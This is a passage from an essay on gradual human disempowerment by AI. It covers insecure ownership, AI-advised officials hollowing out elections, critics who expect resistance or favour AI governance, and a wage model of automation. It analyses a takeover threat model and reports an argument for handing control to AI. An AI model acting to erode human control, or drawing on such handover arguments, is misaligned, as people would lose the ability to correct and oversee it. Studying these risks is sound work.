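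Ownership would also be less secure than it is now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage and start again, but a single change in the law could ruin someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment and can't earn a wage. Pensioners seem safer now than they would be in that world, because the societies that protect them still depend on work by their children and grandchildren.

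Owning something doesn't always mean controlling it, either. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much to collect or how to spend it. Most people whose pension funds hold shares don't know how those shares were voted at the last company meeting. In the same way, a future citizen might own part of a fleet of machines and receive a monthly payment from a business she couldn't understand or redirect.

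The effect of votes and laws depends on whether governments act on them. An election that replaces every minister changes little if the new ministers follow advice from the same AI system as the old ones, and Harari's institutions made of words would be especially exposed to this. The law would still protect people as long as police and officials, whether human or machine, carried out court rulings even when AI systems had advised against it. Voting and legal rights can keep people in charge even if their work is no longer needed, but only while something makes officials respect those rights. Officials now do so partly because they need people's work and cooperation.

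### Whether people would let it happen

Critics think people would notice such a loss and stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post replying to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that societies could respond to problems as they emerge. It guesses that these risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether a handover would be bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, it argues, and AI that did what people wanted might govern better and give them more effective control of their situation.

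This last point is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every delegated decision as a loss, since people haven't lost a decision they can take back. But they may later find that they misjudged the machines or that their own wishes have changed, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest against handovers that people can't reverse.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict that AI would provoke. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to displace them might strike, demand bans or elect different governments long before it could do so. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expected approach of superhuman AI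 a "social singularity".

History gives him some support. English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war over it, and James II was deposed. Millions of people who still had votes, jobs and places in the army would be much harder to push aside than one king. A smooth decline that nobody resists is therefore the least believable part of the gradual story, though resistance could fail, or lead governments to rush into automating their police and armies.

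People could resist most effectively while institutions still needed them, but their wages might not show how long that would last. In one version of Restrepo's model, progress in software determines the pace of automation, and workers with the last skill that machines lack earn a large premium because that skill is scarce. The premium disappears as soon as machines can do that work too. These workers would have the most bargaining power just before they lost it, but they might see little reason to use it while their wages were at their highest.
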